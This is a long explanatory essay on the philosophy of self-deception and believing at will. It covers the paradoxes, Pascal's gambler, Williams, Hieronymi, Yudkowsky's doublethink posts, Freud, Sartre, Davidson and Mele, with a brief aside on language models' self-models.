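# Self-deception: whether a mind can believe what it knows to be false, or mistake its own goals

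## What self-deception is and why it looks impossible

Self-deception is being misled by one's own wishes or fears. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a woman whose business is going to fail. She has seen the balance sheets and heard the customers complain, and she is intelligent enough to work out what this means. But she badly wants the business to succeed and would be ashamed if it didn't, so she maintains that things are picking up. She even takes out a loan because she expects profits soon.

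People recognize self-deception in friends, in politicians and, usually with hindsight, in themselves. Yet philosophers wrote little about it before the 1960s. PhilPapers' *Self-Deception*, an overview of the literature, lists Bishop Butler's sermon on self-deceit and Jean-Paul Sartre's discussion of "bad faith" as exceptions. From the 1960s, interest grew quickly because the idea seemed paradoxical when examined closely.

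### What counts as self-deception

Self-deception is acquiring or keeping a false belief, against the evidence one has, because of a desire or emotion. The person must already have the evidence, so a damning report locked in someone else's drawer would not make the business woman self-deceived. The desire or emotion must help cause the error, so that without it she would probably have read the same figures correctly. It need not be a wish for the belief to be true. A jealous husband may come to believe, on almost no evidence, that his faithful wife is having an affair, even though he wants her to be faithful.

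In the minimal definition from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), the person may also behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. The business woman, for example, might keep putting off a meeting with her accountant. Philosophers disagree about how much such behaviour proves, and about almost everything else in the definition.

Small changes to the story turn it into a case of something else that is easy to confuse with self-deception. If the woman believes her business is finished but tells the bank it is thriving, she is lying, and the false belief is the banker's. If her bookkeeper has given her the wrong figures and she draws the sensible conclusion from them, she has made an honest error.

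Suppose instead that she has only just opened the shop, has no figures, and believes it will do well because she would like it to. That is wishful thinking. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, explain that a wishful thinker's belief lacks support, while a self-deceiver holds hers despite evidence against it. Because evidence comes in degrees, this boundary is blurry, and some philosophers prefer to draw it by requiring that the self-deceiver intend to be deceived.

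Of the four, wilful ignorance is the hardest to distinguish from self-deception. In *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, Lynch imagines a man called Burke whose physical symptoms come either from something harmless or from a disease that is incurable and mostly fatal. Burke avoids the doctor because, if he has the disease, he would rather not know. On Lynch's analysis, Burke believes neither that he is well nor that he is dying. He has a well-founded suspicion and deliberately avoids checking it.

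Lynch's other example is a real person, Albert Speer, a high-ranking Nazi. Speer wrote in his memoirs that a friend had once warned him never to visit a certain concentration camp, and that he then asked nobody about it, "for I did not want to know what was happening there". Several writers treat this as self-deception. Lynch, who is generous in taking the memoir at its word, objects that if Speer had been confident that nothing terrible was going on, he would have had nothing to avoid finding out. Van Leeuwen draws the line a little differently and allows that the wilfully ignorant person can have a comforting belief, which she protects by staying away from places where she might learn better. Lynch's version is more useful for telling cases apart because it distinguishes Burke, who lacks a belief, from the business woman, who has a false one.

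### A model copied from deceiving other people

The problem begins with the definition of deception. The modern debate goes back to Raphael Demos's 1960 paper "Lying to Oneself". Bruce's 1975 doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Self-Deception*, reproduces the definition on which Demos based his paper: B deceives C when B intends to give C a mistaken belief, succeeds, and knows that what he tells C is false. This definition doesn't require B and C to be different people. If they are the same person, the result is what philosophers now call the traditional model of self-deception, in which a person knows that some statement p is false and intentionally brings himself to believe p.

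The model explains why self-deception is more than a mistake, since self-deceivers form the false belief on purpose. It also explains why people blame them, since on this account they could have chosen not to deceive themselves. But it leads to two paradoxes.

The static paradox concerns the state of mind that the self-deceiver ends up in. For the business woman, p is "my business will survive".

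1. To deceive someone into believing p, the deceiver must believe that p is false. (If she has come round to p herself, she is no longer deceiving anyone.)
2. The deception succeeds only if the person deceived believes p.
3. In self-deception one and the same person is deceiver and deceived.
4. So the self-deceiver believes p and, at the same time, believes that p is false.
5. Nobody can knowingly believe a thing and its opposite at the same time.
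6. So nobody can deceive herself.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, so it matters exactly what that step rules out. It would be a contradiction to describe the woman as believing that her business will survive and also *not* believing it. Step 4 is different, as Baghramian and Nicholson point out, because it gives her two beliefs with opposite contents, which is at least not a contradiction in the description. People often hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing. A person can even believe p, and believe that p is false, without ever combining the two into the absurd belief that p is both true and false.

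Self-deception is much more puzzling than ordinary confusion because the self-deceiver's two beliefs are obvious opposites. On the traditional model, her recognition of the unwelcome truth also moves her to produce the other belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, even someone who accepts that contradictory beliefs are possible may balk at beliefs that contradict each other this openly.

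Numbers make the difficulty sharper. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, suggests that readers who think in degrees of belief should take "she believes p" to mean that her degree of belief in p is above 0.5, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence. By the rules of probability, a credence in p and a credence in its negation add up to 1:

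credence(p) + credence(not-p) = 1

If the woman gives her business a 0.3 chance of surviving, the rules of probability require her to give it a 0.7 chance of failing, and the two numbers cannot both be above one half. Real people break these rules, so the arithmetic proves only that a self-deceiver of the traditional kind cannot be coherent, not that she cannot exist.

Bruce thought that Demos had understated the problem. Someone who deceives another person also tries to keep that person from knowing the truth. A self-deceiver would therefore know the truth as deceiver and not know it as victim. This is the same contradiction as in the lamp example, so it cannot be true, however muddled the person is.

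The dynamic paradox concerns the process. It asks how anyone could get into the state of being self-deceived by trying to.

1. Deceiving someone is something one does intentionally. Giving out false information by accident does not count.
2. To do something intentionally, one must know that one is doing it.
3. So a person who deceives herself into believing p knows that she is trying to plant a false belief in her own mind.
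4. Nobody falls for a deception while knowing this about it.
5. So the attempt fails.

If the business woman tells herself that her accountant has always been a pessimist, but knows she is doing so only because the numbers are bad, the thought no longer comforts her, because she sees through her own strategy. Having no strategy doesn't help either. Mele observes that deceivers normally succeed because they have a strategy and carry it out, and without one it is unclear why she would end up with the convenient belief rather than some other.

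Solving one of the two paradoxes may not solve the other. For example, someone who has completely forgotten a truth she once knew does not hold contradictory beliefs. But if she set out to forget it, we still have to explain how her awareness of the plan did not stop it from working.

### The philosophers who said it cannot happen

A minority accepted the conclusion. In 1967 Stanley Paluch argued for it from what people can say about themselves. He claimed that anyone who could say "I know that p is true, and I believe that it is false" would not be self-deceived, because she would have recognized the deception. He also claimed that nobody counts as knowing the one thing and believing the other unless she could say so. Together the two claims rule out self-deception as the traditional model describes it. The second claim is much weaker than the first. People can be vain, jealous or in love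 without being able to say so, and Paluch's argument needs a reason why belief should be different.

If self-deception in the strict sense is incoherent, people who seem to deceive themselves must be doing something else. Mary Haight suggested in 1980, according to Baghramian and Nicholson, that they are deceiving others. No doubt some are, but this explanation fits the business woman poorly, because she is running up a debt that she will have to repay herself, and people don't usually do that to keep up a pretence.

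In *On Self-Deception*, Kipp (1980) complained that after two decades of scholarly work the problem "still awaits convincing theoretical resolution". Kipp held that no motive or strategy could keep the supposed self-deceiver from realising that the belief is false. In 2003, Steffan Borge objected that philosophers who try to rescue the idea from its paradoxes give up either the "self" or the "deception". In Borge's view, what people call self-deception is a failure to understand their own emotions and how these affect their lives.

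A sceptic still has to describe the people whom everyone else calls self-deceived. Griffioen (2010), in *The irrational project*, works through the options with an invented neurologist, Parker, who specialises in Parkinson's disease. Parker's hands shake except when he uses them. He stumbles with nothing in his way, he has begun to shuffle, and the disease runs in his family, but he attributes his symptoms to stress at work. One sceptical reading is that Parker is ignorant, because he has overlooked the symptoms, has failed to see what they indicate, or is wrong about what he believes. The other is that a pathological condition compels him to deny that he is ill.

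Both readings are hard to accept, because Parker presumably would not overlook these symptoms in a patient, and nothing in the story suggests that he has lost the ability to think about them. Philosophers who hold that self-deception is real add that Parker's error has something to do with what he wants and that he was capable of avoiding it, two facts that the sceptical readings leave out.

Most philosophers did not follow the sceptics, mainly because there are too many people like Parker, and neither "ignorant" nor "compelled" describes them well. Mele adds that the sceptics mostly begin with a definition of deceiving, then find that nothing could satisfy it when deceiver and victim are the same person. But "deceived" also has weaker uses. A man who says that, unless he is deceived, he left his keys in the car means only "unless I am mistaken".

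Mele compares the question with an argument about addiction. Suppose people have always taken addictions to be diseases, perhaps even by definition, and this turns out to be a bad account of how addicts behave. Nobody would conclude that there are no addicts. Similarly, people talk about self-deception to explain something they have observed, and it takes investigation to find out what it consists in.

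Ordinary usage does not help the sceptics much either. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024), in *Self-Deception*, ran three experiments on what lay people count as self-deception. An intention to deceive oneself, a motive, or a change of belief was enough on its own to incline participants to use the word, but they required none of the three. Most participants seemed to add up the features of a case and compare it with a typical one. If so, the first steps of the paradoxes do not follow from any everyday definition. The paradoxes remain a serious problem for anyone who insists that a self-deceiver must know the truth *and* intend the falsehood. According to PhilPapers' history of the subject, later philosophers have mostly taken the reality of self-deception for granted and argued about what kind of state it is and how people get into it.

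### Being wrong about one's own goals

The business woman is wrong about a company, but people can also be wrong about their own goals. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen take an example from the television series *Crazy Ex-Girlfriend*. Rebecca, a successful New York lawyer, runs into Josh, whom she once dated at summer camp, and learns that he is moving back to his home town in California. She quits her job and moves there too. She says she wants to live near the beach and be happy, but the audience can see that she moved for Josh.

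An agent's *goal* is what its choices steer toward, which may differ from what it says or believes it wants. One way to find out Rebecca's goal is to ask what she would have done if Josh had been moving to Nebraska. Her *self-model* is how her mind represents its own beliefs, goals and ways of reasoning, accurately or not. In her self-model, she is moving for the beach, but her choices steer toward Josh.

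Errors about the world tend to bring errors about oneself. If someone asked the businesswoman how she became so optimistic, she would probably answer that she had looked at the figures and weighed them fairly. Some philosophers, including Richard Holton, think this kind of mistake about oneself is essential to self-deception. On that view, a person who cheerfully admits to ignoring bad news because she cherishes a belief is not self-deceived.

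Mistakes about goals also need not raise the static paradox. On the traditional model, the business woman must hold two contradictory beliefs. Rebecca needs only a goal and a false belief about it, and these do not contradict each other, any more than a limp contradicts the belief that one walks normally. (The paradox returns if one insists that, somewhere in her mind, she also knows why she moved.) But her case is harder to tell from honest error, since people often have a poor idea of why they did something. To count as self-deceived, Rebecca must have good evidence about her real reason, and some desire or emotion must keep her from accepting it. That emotion could be embarrassment at having given up a career for a boy from summer camp.

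A system need not be human to have goals or a self-model in these senses, and researchers have looked for similar errors in language models. A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, having learned from a vast amount of writing which piece is likely to come next. Its developers can then change how it behaves through further training. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of material. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of its outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. Many models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. Like a person's thinking aloud, this text may or may not accurately describe where the answer came from.

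## Pascal's gambler: trying to believe by decision

The dynamic paradox is easiest to examine in someone who hides nothing from himself. Imagine a gambler who thinks God probably does not exist, with a credence of 0.1 that he does. He comes across an argument by the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal that a believer stands to gain infinite happiness if God exists and loses very little if not. Even a one-in-ten chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, so the gambler concludes that he ought to believe. Critics have found many faults in this calculation, but suppose he finds none. He now has a very strong reason to want the belief but no new evidence for it, and his credence is still 0.1.

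(If God does exist, the gambler's new belief would be true and he would not count as self-deceived. His difficulty is the same either way, because he would be believing against the evidence as he sees it.)

In Pascal's *Pensées*, published in 1670 after his death, the gambler accepts the bet but protests that he is "so made" that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to weaken his passions and copy people who once had the same trouble, rather than offering him more proofs or a larger prize. Those people began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. In the English translation that Lumen Learning reprints, acting this way will "naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness". The gambler says this is just what he fears, and Pascal asks what he has to lose.

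### Why a bigger reward would not help

In a similar challenge in 1988, the philosopher William Alston asked his readers whether they could, at that moment, start to believe that the United States was still a British colony if someone offered them $500,000,000. He was sure that he could not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), several later writers have taken the same approach, and one called this simple argument "entirely convincing".

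Bennett's *Why is Belief Involuntary?* sets aside some uninteresting ways in which bribes and threats can produce beliefs. Suppose you tell Bennett that he would never threaten anybody, and he replies that he will kick you on both shins unless you believe that he would. You would probably believe it at once, but only because the threat is evidence that he would. A reward can also get someone to do something that leads to a belief. For example, a person who wants to believe that the lights are on in her office can flip the switch.

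Bennett asks whether anyone could acquire a belief in response to a reward "just like that", as people raise an arm when someone pays them to. Raising an arm requires events in the nerves, but nobody has to plan them. Bennett uses "believe" to mean "regard as highly likely", so the gambler must raise his credence from 0.1 to something much higher without finding evidence or doing anything else first.

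The gambler can start acting as if God exists right away. Philosophers call this acceptance, and it is as voluntary as any other conduct. Alston suspected that many people who say they chose a belief have really chosen to act on an assumption. But acting this way would not win the gambler his bet on the terms he has agreed to.

### Williams's argument

David Hume thought that human psychology prevents people from believing at will. People can picture a man's head on a horse's body, he wrote, but they cannot make themselves believe that such an animal ever existed. Bernard Williams went further in "Deciding to Believe" (1973). He argued that no creature could believe at will, because beliefs "aim at truth" and to believe something is to take it to be so. By contrast, most of us cannot blush at will only because of how we happen to be built, and we can imagine someone who could.

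He made the argument in a few lines, and commentators have had to reconstruct it. Harvard's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a seminar handout, finds two arguments in the passage. One is about the moment of decision:

1. If the gambler can believe in God at will, he can choose to believe in God whether or not God exists.
2. Whatever he can choose to do, he can choose in full awareness of what he is doing.
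3. Nobody can choose, in full awareness, to believe something whether or not it is true.
4. So the gambler cannot believe in God at will.

Step 3 is doubtful. Bennett points out that a person could set out to make himself believe something, expecting to be deluded and wanting to be. The handout traces the trouble to an ambiguity in "whether or not it is true", which may describe the gambler's choice or the belief he is choosing. He can choose without regard to the truth even though he hopes to end up believing that God exists.

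The argument about what happens afterwards is harder to answer:

1. If the gambler can believe at will, he must be able to know that he can.
2. To know this, he must be able to know on some occasion: "I acquired this belief by deciding to, and I still hold it on that basis."
3. A belief that someone acquires by deciding to is one that he acquires regardless of whether it is true.
4. So he would have to know, of a belief he still holds, that it rests on nothing to do with its truth.
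5. Nobody can know this about a belief and go on holding it.
6. So the gambler cannot believe at will.

In 1979 Barbara Winters objected that what sustains a belief may differ from what first produced it. Her example, recounted in *"Believing at will is possible" – or is it?*, was her belief about where the Louvre is. She may have learned the location from a schoolteacher, but she has since seen the building in Paris, so her belief no longer depends on the teacher. Similarly, the gambler could know that he had once willed himself to believe in God, as long as he thought he now had better grounds.

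Winters also imagined a woman asked to decide that a gentleman, not a hungry tiger, is in the next room. If she walks in without her gun, we may conclude that she believes a gentleman is there. But she can regard herself as believing it only if she takes something, such as the absence of growling, as a sign that it is true.

On Winters's account, a person cannot think, "I believe this, and my belief neither came from anything connected with its truth nor rests on any such thing now." This limits what people can think about their beliefs, but not which beliefs they can have. A man's faith could rest entirely on his hopes, provided that his self-model represents it as better grounded.

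Her account leaves a gap at the start. When the gambler first takes on the supposed belief, he has no grounds for it yet, so it is hard to see why it should count as a belief. Some beliefs avoid this problem because holding them makes them true. The philosopher Mark Johnston imagined someone offering him a million dollars if he could get himself to believe that he would be a millionaire. If he managed it, he would immediately have excellent evidence that he was right. The gambler's belief does not work this way, because God's existence does not depend on what he believes.

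Bennett's own objection to Williams is a story about an imaginary community called Credam, whose members can acquire a belief by willing it. They do this rarely, and only with claims for which they already see some evidence. A Credamite who thinks the evidence against a claim is stronger wills himself to find the claim more probable, succeeds, and instantly forgets having done so. If a neighbour later tells him what he did, he either doesn't believe it or accepts it and usually loses the belief, at which point the memory comes back. Every Credamite therefore knows that he sometimes acquires beliefs at will, although he can never remember willing a belief he still holds, and this is enough to defeat step 2.

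Bennett did not think the Credamites were possible, but he thought Williams had given no good reason to rule them out. He added that if Williams's reasoning worked, it would also rule out acquiring a belief through hypnosis, which Williams thought coherent. Bennett had planned to supply a better argument, but he says at the start of his paper that he failed.

### The wrong kind of reason

Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, denies that the Credamites believe at will. In her view, they quickly *make themselves* believe. She compares them to someone with the godlike power to produce soup just by deciding that there should be soup. He makes soup more easily than an ordinary cook does, but not more voluntarily, because making soup was already voluntary. The soup is still something he makes rather than something he does, and the same is true of a Credamite's belief.

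Her explanation of why believing cannot itself be the voluntary act starts from what a reason is. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), she proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. For example, a butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he committed the murder. Now suppose that a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that he did, and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe he is guilty, but the threat bears on whether that belief would be good to have, not on whether he did it.

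Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, describes what happens when each kind of reason succeeds. If the evidence about revenge convinces you, you already believe the butler did it, and there is nothing left to do. If the mob's threat convinces you, you believe it would be good to believe he did it, which is a conclusion about a state of mind and not about the butler.

The gambler is in this position. Pascal's argument has convinced him that believing in God would benefit him. A larger reward would only make him surer of that benefit, so no reward is large enough to make him believe that God exists.

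Hieronymi offers a test that distinguishes deciding to believe from ordinary action. Someone who decides to make soup is committed from that moment to the whole activity, and one can ask her whether it is worth dirtying a pot. Suppose a Credamite decides to believe something, but his special power to do so fails. One can ask him why the belief seemed good to have, but it makes no sense to ask why he thinks it true, because he doesn't. His decision committed him only to producing the belief, not to believing it.

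Hieronymi's explanation is the best of those on offer because it does not depend on what the gambler remembers or knows about himself. But it rules out in principle only believing *for* a practical reason. She grants that believers with the right psychology could make themselves believe something in an instant, as the Credamites do. If ordinary people can't, that is because of how their minds happen to work, so the rest of the gambler's trouble looks more like being unable to blush at will.

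Some philosophers also think that belief at will is possible when the evidence is evenly balanced. Blake Roeber's *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* defends this view with the example of someone walking towards a blurred road sign. From far away she should have no opinion about what it says, and from two feet away she should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber thinks that at some point in between, the evidence supports believing and withholding belief equally, and that she can then do either. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century friar, reported that in his experience the will could not produce belief even when the evidence was balanced. Even if Roeber is right, his argument doesn't help a gambler who thinks the odds are nine to one against, because that gambler's evidence isn't balanced.

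### The long way round

Pascal's method is consistent with Hieronymi's argument, because going to mass is an ordinary action and the belief, if it comes, is a result of it. Williams accepted that such "roundabout routes" exist, but thought they were deeply irrational and worked only through self-deception, because the gambler would at some stage have to stop being aware of what he was doing. Other philosophers have said the same. Whether people can simply forget such a plan over time is a question for the next case.

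J. Thomas Cook, in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, argues that people who decide to believe something need not forget anything. His example is Nick, an ambitious biology student at a small fundamentalist college. Nick believes that God created species as scripture says, and he realises that this belief will ruin his career. He does not want to pretend to accept evolution for the rest of his life, so he decides to believe in it. To bring this about, he enrols at Harvard, knowing that people tend to adopt the views of those they admire, that beliefs drift into line with behaviour, and that habits of attention affect what one counts as evidence.

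Six years later Nick has a doctorate and accepts evolution. He remembers the whole plan and smiles at the "benighted bumpkin" who needed one. His standard of evidence has also changed: he used to treat scripture as the final authority on disputed questions, and now thinks that was a mistake. So he can know that his belief began as a career move and still regard it as well founded, as Winters's account allows. This change of standard may also be what Pascal meant by deadening the gambler's acuteness.

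Nick's story is easier to accept because he ends up with the truth, but Cook insists that it would work just as well in reverse, with an evolutionary biologist who trains himself into creationism. Cook would not call that self-deception either, since the biologist hides nothing from himself. But the biologist would meet the definition given at the outset, which does not require hiding anything. If such a person is possible, knowing the plan does not always make it fail, and the dynamic paradox does not hold for slow plans. Cook's evidence is an invented story, but it is believable because universities, churches and armies do change what people find obvious.

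### Doublethink

Nick could still see clearly, by his own lights, when he chose his future error or insight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human rationality, argued in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* (2007) that nobody can make that kind of choice well. His title comes from George Orwell's novel *1984*, where "doublethink" means holding two contradictory beliefs at once and accepting both. In the scene Yudkowsky quotes, the official O'Brien burns a photograph and then says he does not remember it. His prisoner is horrified that he might be sincere.

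Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a wise person would decide when to be rational and keep whichever biases made her happy. A driver, for example, might enjoy believing that she is more skilled than she is. To find out whether the pleasure is worth the danger, she needs an accurate estimate of her skill and of the chance of a crash. She must then forget the estimate to enjoy the illusion, and forget that she forgot it. If she skips the estimate, she is choosing without knowing the risk, and may end up in a wheelchair.

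Yudkowsky is right that nobody can tell how much harm a bias will do without the knowledge that the bias would distort. He is less convincing when he adds that people "cannot unsee" what they have seen. Nick came to look at the old evidence differently without having to unsee it. But Yudkowsky's argument helps to show what Nick lost: after six years, he could no longer judge by his earlier standards whether the bargain had been a good one. Similarly, a driver who had trained herself to be overconfident would have no way of noticing when the roads became more dangerous.

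Yudkowsky also proposed that people who say they chose a belief may not actually hold it. A person cannot make herself believe that the sky is green, he wrote, but she might be able to believe that she believes it. This is belief in belief, an error in a person's model of her own mind. In another essay, quoted on the AI Alignment Forum's page on self-deception, he applies the idea to a woman who had tried Pascal's method. She had thought she was an atheist at school, decided to act as if she believed in God, and told him that in time she really came to believe. Yudkowsky noticed that she kept saying "I believe in God" but never "There is a God", and that she talked about how her belief helped her but never about God helping her. He concluded that she had not made herself believe in God, but had deceived herself into thinking she had.

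He may have been right, but one conversation with an unsympathetic listener is weak evidence. Many people who have never doubted God's existence talk about what their faith does for them. Bennett uses a formula on which someone believes a thing if she is disposed to act in ways that would get her what she wants if it were true. A better test, following that formula, would be whether the woman prayed when she was alone and frightened, and whether she expected anything to come of it.

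In 2009 a commenter called kurige wrote on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, that their world-view had moved from blind faith to something near Orwellian doublethink. Kurige said they had chosen to believe in God, "deliberately and consciously", and that this choice had no effect on whether God exists. In *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive*, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could go on holding a belief they knew had no connection with reality.

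Kurige had not quite said that. Other readers pointed out in the comments that any sensible believer or atheist would accept the remark about God's existence, since nobody's opinion determines whether God exists. The remark does not mean that God's existence had no influence on kurige's opinion. Kurige then explained that "doublethink" had been a careless choice of word. They had remembered that it meant holding two contradictory beliefs, but forgotten that it also meant denying objective reality. They held to both religion and science, and where the two disagreed they assumed that they had misunderstood one of them. This may be mistaken, but someone who thinks this way expects the truth to be consistent. Kurige was not in the gambler's position, so the exchange is poor evidence that anybody is.

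Yudkowsky admits in his post that he also hoped to create a self-fulfilling prophecy when he wrote that nobody can believe the sky is green by an act of will. He had not been "a dispassionate reporter of the existing facts". People who keep telling themselves that they can't get away with doublethink will remember this when tempted, and so will find it harder to fool themselves.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be deceiving himself about his own capacity for self-deception. Yudkowsky answered that he had only ever denied *deliberate* self-deception. Hanson objected that deliberateness comes in degrees, and that ruling out the extreme case leaves most of the others possible. Another reader said Yudkowsky's view that doublethink is impossible was mere belief in belief. Yudkowsky replied that some beliefs about oneself, such as "I have the willpower to pass up that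 cookie", tend to come true when one holds them. This is the same kind of case as Johnston's millionaire. It is a fair defence of the slogan as a private discipline, but it gives no reason to think the slogan is true of other people, especially those who have never heard it.

A later LessWrong post, *On self-deception*, tries to show that even a deliberate plan could succeed. In its thought experiment, a superintelligent AI can write false arguments whose flaws no human can easily detect. The author asks it to write a library of books, one for each major religion and one for atheism, each designed to convert him in particular, taking into account that he disagrees and knows he is being manipulated. He throws dice, gets the Zoroastrian book, reads it and becomes a Zoroastrian, praising Ahura Mazda when a friend protests that he can't mean it.

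The reader has not believed anything at will. He committed himself to reading a book, and the book then gave him what he took to be reasons for thinking Zoroastrianism true, which are the right kind of reasons in Hieronymi's sense, though bad ones. But he knew beforehand that the book would convince him whatever the truth was, and by the rules of probability this should have protected him:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of being convinced if it is true ÷ chance of being convinced if it is false)

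For these books both chances are close to 1, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds should stay where they were. His finding a book convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. To be taken in, he must fail to apply what he knows about the library to the argument he is reading. People often fail in this way, as when an advertisement works on someone who knows what advertisements are for. A later case takes up the logical question of whether a mind that reasoned perfectly about its own beliefs could fail like this.

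So Yudkowsky's remark about the green sky is right if it means that deciding to believe something is not enough to make you believe it. Whatever prize someone offers the gambler, his credence will still be 0.1 a second later. But none of these arguments proves that it must still be 0.1 after ten years of attending Mass, even if he remembers why he started going. To learn how often such a plan works, we would have to study people rather than the concept of belief, and Alston doubted that anyone could rely on it.

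## The student who will not look at her grades: rival accounts of one mind

Pascal's gambler knowingly followed a plan, but most people who seem self-deceived have no such plan, or none they could describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in her biology class but never looks at her quiz and test results, claiming that she got everything right and has no need to check. In fact her marks are poor. When her teacher tries to discuss them after a lesson, she hurries away, and she ignores the teacher's email with the subject line "your class performance". She seems calm and confident, but she feels a flash of dread at the thought of reading the email or seeing her results.

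An account of Ellen's mind has to explain why she avoids and dreads her results, since a student who was simply confident would do neither. Philosophers call this conflict between what she says and how she acts and feels *tension*. The account also has to explain why this wish has distorted her judgement when others haven't. José Luis Bermúdez raised this *selectivity problem*, the question of why only some wishes lead to false beliefs, in 1997. Ellen presumably wishes she had more money too, but she doesn't believe she is rich.

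### A censor that must know what it hides

On the traditional model, Ellen knows she is failing and intentionally hides this from herself. To escape the paradoxes, defenders usually divide her mind into one part that hides the truth and another that is fooled. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, proposed the best-known division. He separated the conscious self, or ego, from a store of unconscious drives, the id, and supposed that a censor between them keeps certain thoughts out of consciousness. In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre (1943) compares the censor to a border with customs, passport checks and currency control.

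On this view, Ellen's knowledge of her grades is outside her conscious mind. The censor steers her away from anything that might make her aware of it, and she feels dread without knowing why. In Sartre's phrase, this is "a lie without a liar", because Ellen is deceived without having lied to herself.

Sartre's objection starts from Freud's observation that when the analyst gets close to the truth, the patient often becomes defiant, refuses to speak, invents fantastic dreams or even gives up the treatment. Sartre asks which part of the patient is resisting. It can't be the ego, which knows no more about the hidden drive than the analyst does, and which usually chose the treatment. Nor can it be the drive, which is trying to become conscious, as the analyst wants it to.

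The remaining part, the censor, must understand where the analyst's questions are leading if it is to resist at the right moment. It must also tell forbidden thoughts from permitted ones, since it lets hunger and thirst through. So the censor is aware of the truth in order to remain unaware of it. Sartre concludes that the censor is itself in bad faith. The original puzzle about the whole person therefore recurs in one of her parts.

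Ellen's inbox raises the same difficulty. She presumably opens messages from her friends, so something in her must read and understand the subject line of her teacher's message before she leaves it unopened.

A Freudian could deny Sartre's assumption that all knowing involves being aware that one knows, by pointing out that a spam filter sorts messages without being aware of anything. Some psychologists think that people can pursue goals flexibly without being conscious of them, although philosophers dispute whether this research applies to self-deception. But a censor that works like a filter has no intention to deceive, so Ellen would no longer resemble someone who lies to another person, and that resemblance was the reason for dividing her mind. If the censor does understand what it is doing, it has the same problem as the self-deceiver.

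Sartre thought bad faith happens within a single consciousness. He describes a woman on a first date who knows what the man wants and that she will have to decide sooner or later. The man takes her hand. Leaving it there would mean agreeing to flirt, and withdrawing it would spoil the evening. So she talks loftily about life and does not notice that her hand is still in his.

A person who keeps turning away from something has to keep track of where it is. This fits Ellen, who could hardly avoid her results so reliably if she had no idea what they were. Sartre also thought that bad faith is unstable and that people suddenly awaken from it, which would explain why her dread comes in flashes. But his description doesn't explain why she is in bad faith about biology and honest with herself about her bank balance.

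### Davidson's boundary

The American philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to divide the mind without putting a small deceiver inside it. He began with the difference between a cause and a reason. If you grow a beautiful flower because you want your neighbour to come into your garden, and she comes in to look at it, your wish caused her visit but wasn't her reason for coming. She may not even know about your wish. This is normal between two people, but Davidson argued that people are irrational when something similar happens inside one mind, and one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

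On his account, Ellen believes that she is failing. This belief is painful, so she has a motive to believe the opposite, and she tries to, perhaps by dwelling on a question she answered well. She ends up with both beliefs. The painful belief also sustains the comforting one, because each new email gives her another motive to protect it.

Davidson postulated a boundary in the mind that stops Ellen from putting her two beliefs together. Neither belief has to be unconscious. The boundary also shuts out a rule she follows in the rest of her life, which is to believe whatever all her evidence supports.

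Commentators disagree about how deeply Davidson's account divides the mind. Van Leeuwen treats it as a Freudian view in which one part of the mind deceives another, and cites Mark Johnston's complaint that, taken literally, it makes self-deception look like multiple personality. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the division "relatively modest". This seems the fairer reading, because Davidson denied that his account required a little agent in each division.

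The account easily explains Ellen's avoidance and dread, since it says she believes she is failing. But the boundary itself explains very little, because saying that it separates Ellen's two beliefs mostly repeats that she doesn't put them together. Davidson used such boundaries to describe irrational people coherently, and did not claim that anyone could find them by introspection.

Philosophers who think self-deception is intentional can answer the selectivity problem simply by saying that Ellen is biased about biology because she means to be. Their critics reply that we would still need to know why she formed this intention rather than others, and why some such intentions succeed and others fail.

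### The official who forgets

The steps of a self-deceptive plan can also be separated in time. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, an official who has done something illegal destroys the records and writes false diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget doing so within a few months. When investigators question her a year later, she looks at the diary, finds nothing incriminating and sincerely believes that she was not involved.

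The official never holds contradictory beliefs at the same time. She knows about her plan only while she is carrying it out, and she has forgotten it by the time she is fooled. If the story is possible, someone can intentionally deceive herself, and both paradoxes have a solution. Smaller cases may be easier to imagine than someone forgetting a crime so quickly. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić 2025) describes someone who writes down the wrong time for a boring meeting because he wants to miss it, and later misses it because of what he wrote.

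Cases like these show that a person can forget a plan to deceive herself, but they don't help much with Ellen. She is hurrying away from her teacher today, so her self-deception isn't the result of something she arranged last term. The official, by contrast, has no reason to avoid her diary and reads it without dread. Neil Levy objected in 2004 that many such drawn-out cases lack the tension of ordinary self-deception. Self-deception can also happen almost at once, as when a philosopher stays convinced that her article is excellent while reading a journal's accurate criticisms of it.

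Even the official, who intends to be deceived, relies on ordinary forgetting, which would have happened whether or not she was counting on it. Johnston called such processes "autonomous means". If they can produce a convenient belief without an intention to guide them, Ellen may not need one to deceive herself.

### Bias without intention

Alfred Mele thinks she doesn't. He describes four ways in which a wish can mislead someone who never sets out to be misled. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, illustrates them with invented people:

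- Rex wants to believe that a journal was wrong to reject his article, so he decides that the referees misunderstood it. He discounts evidence that he would otherwise have accepted.
- Sid is fond of a classmate, Roz, who turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. He concludes that she is playing hard to get, and so counts evidence against his hope as evidence for it.
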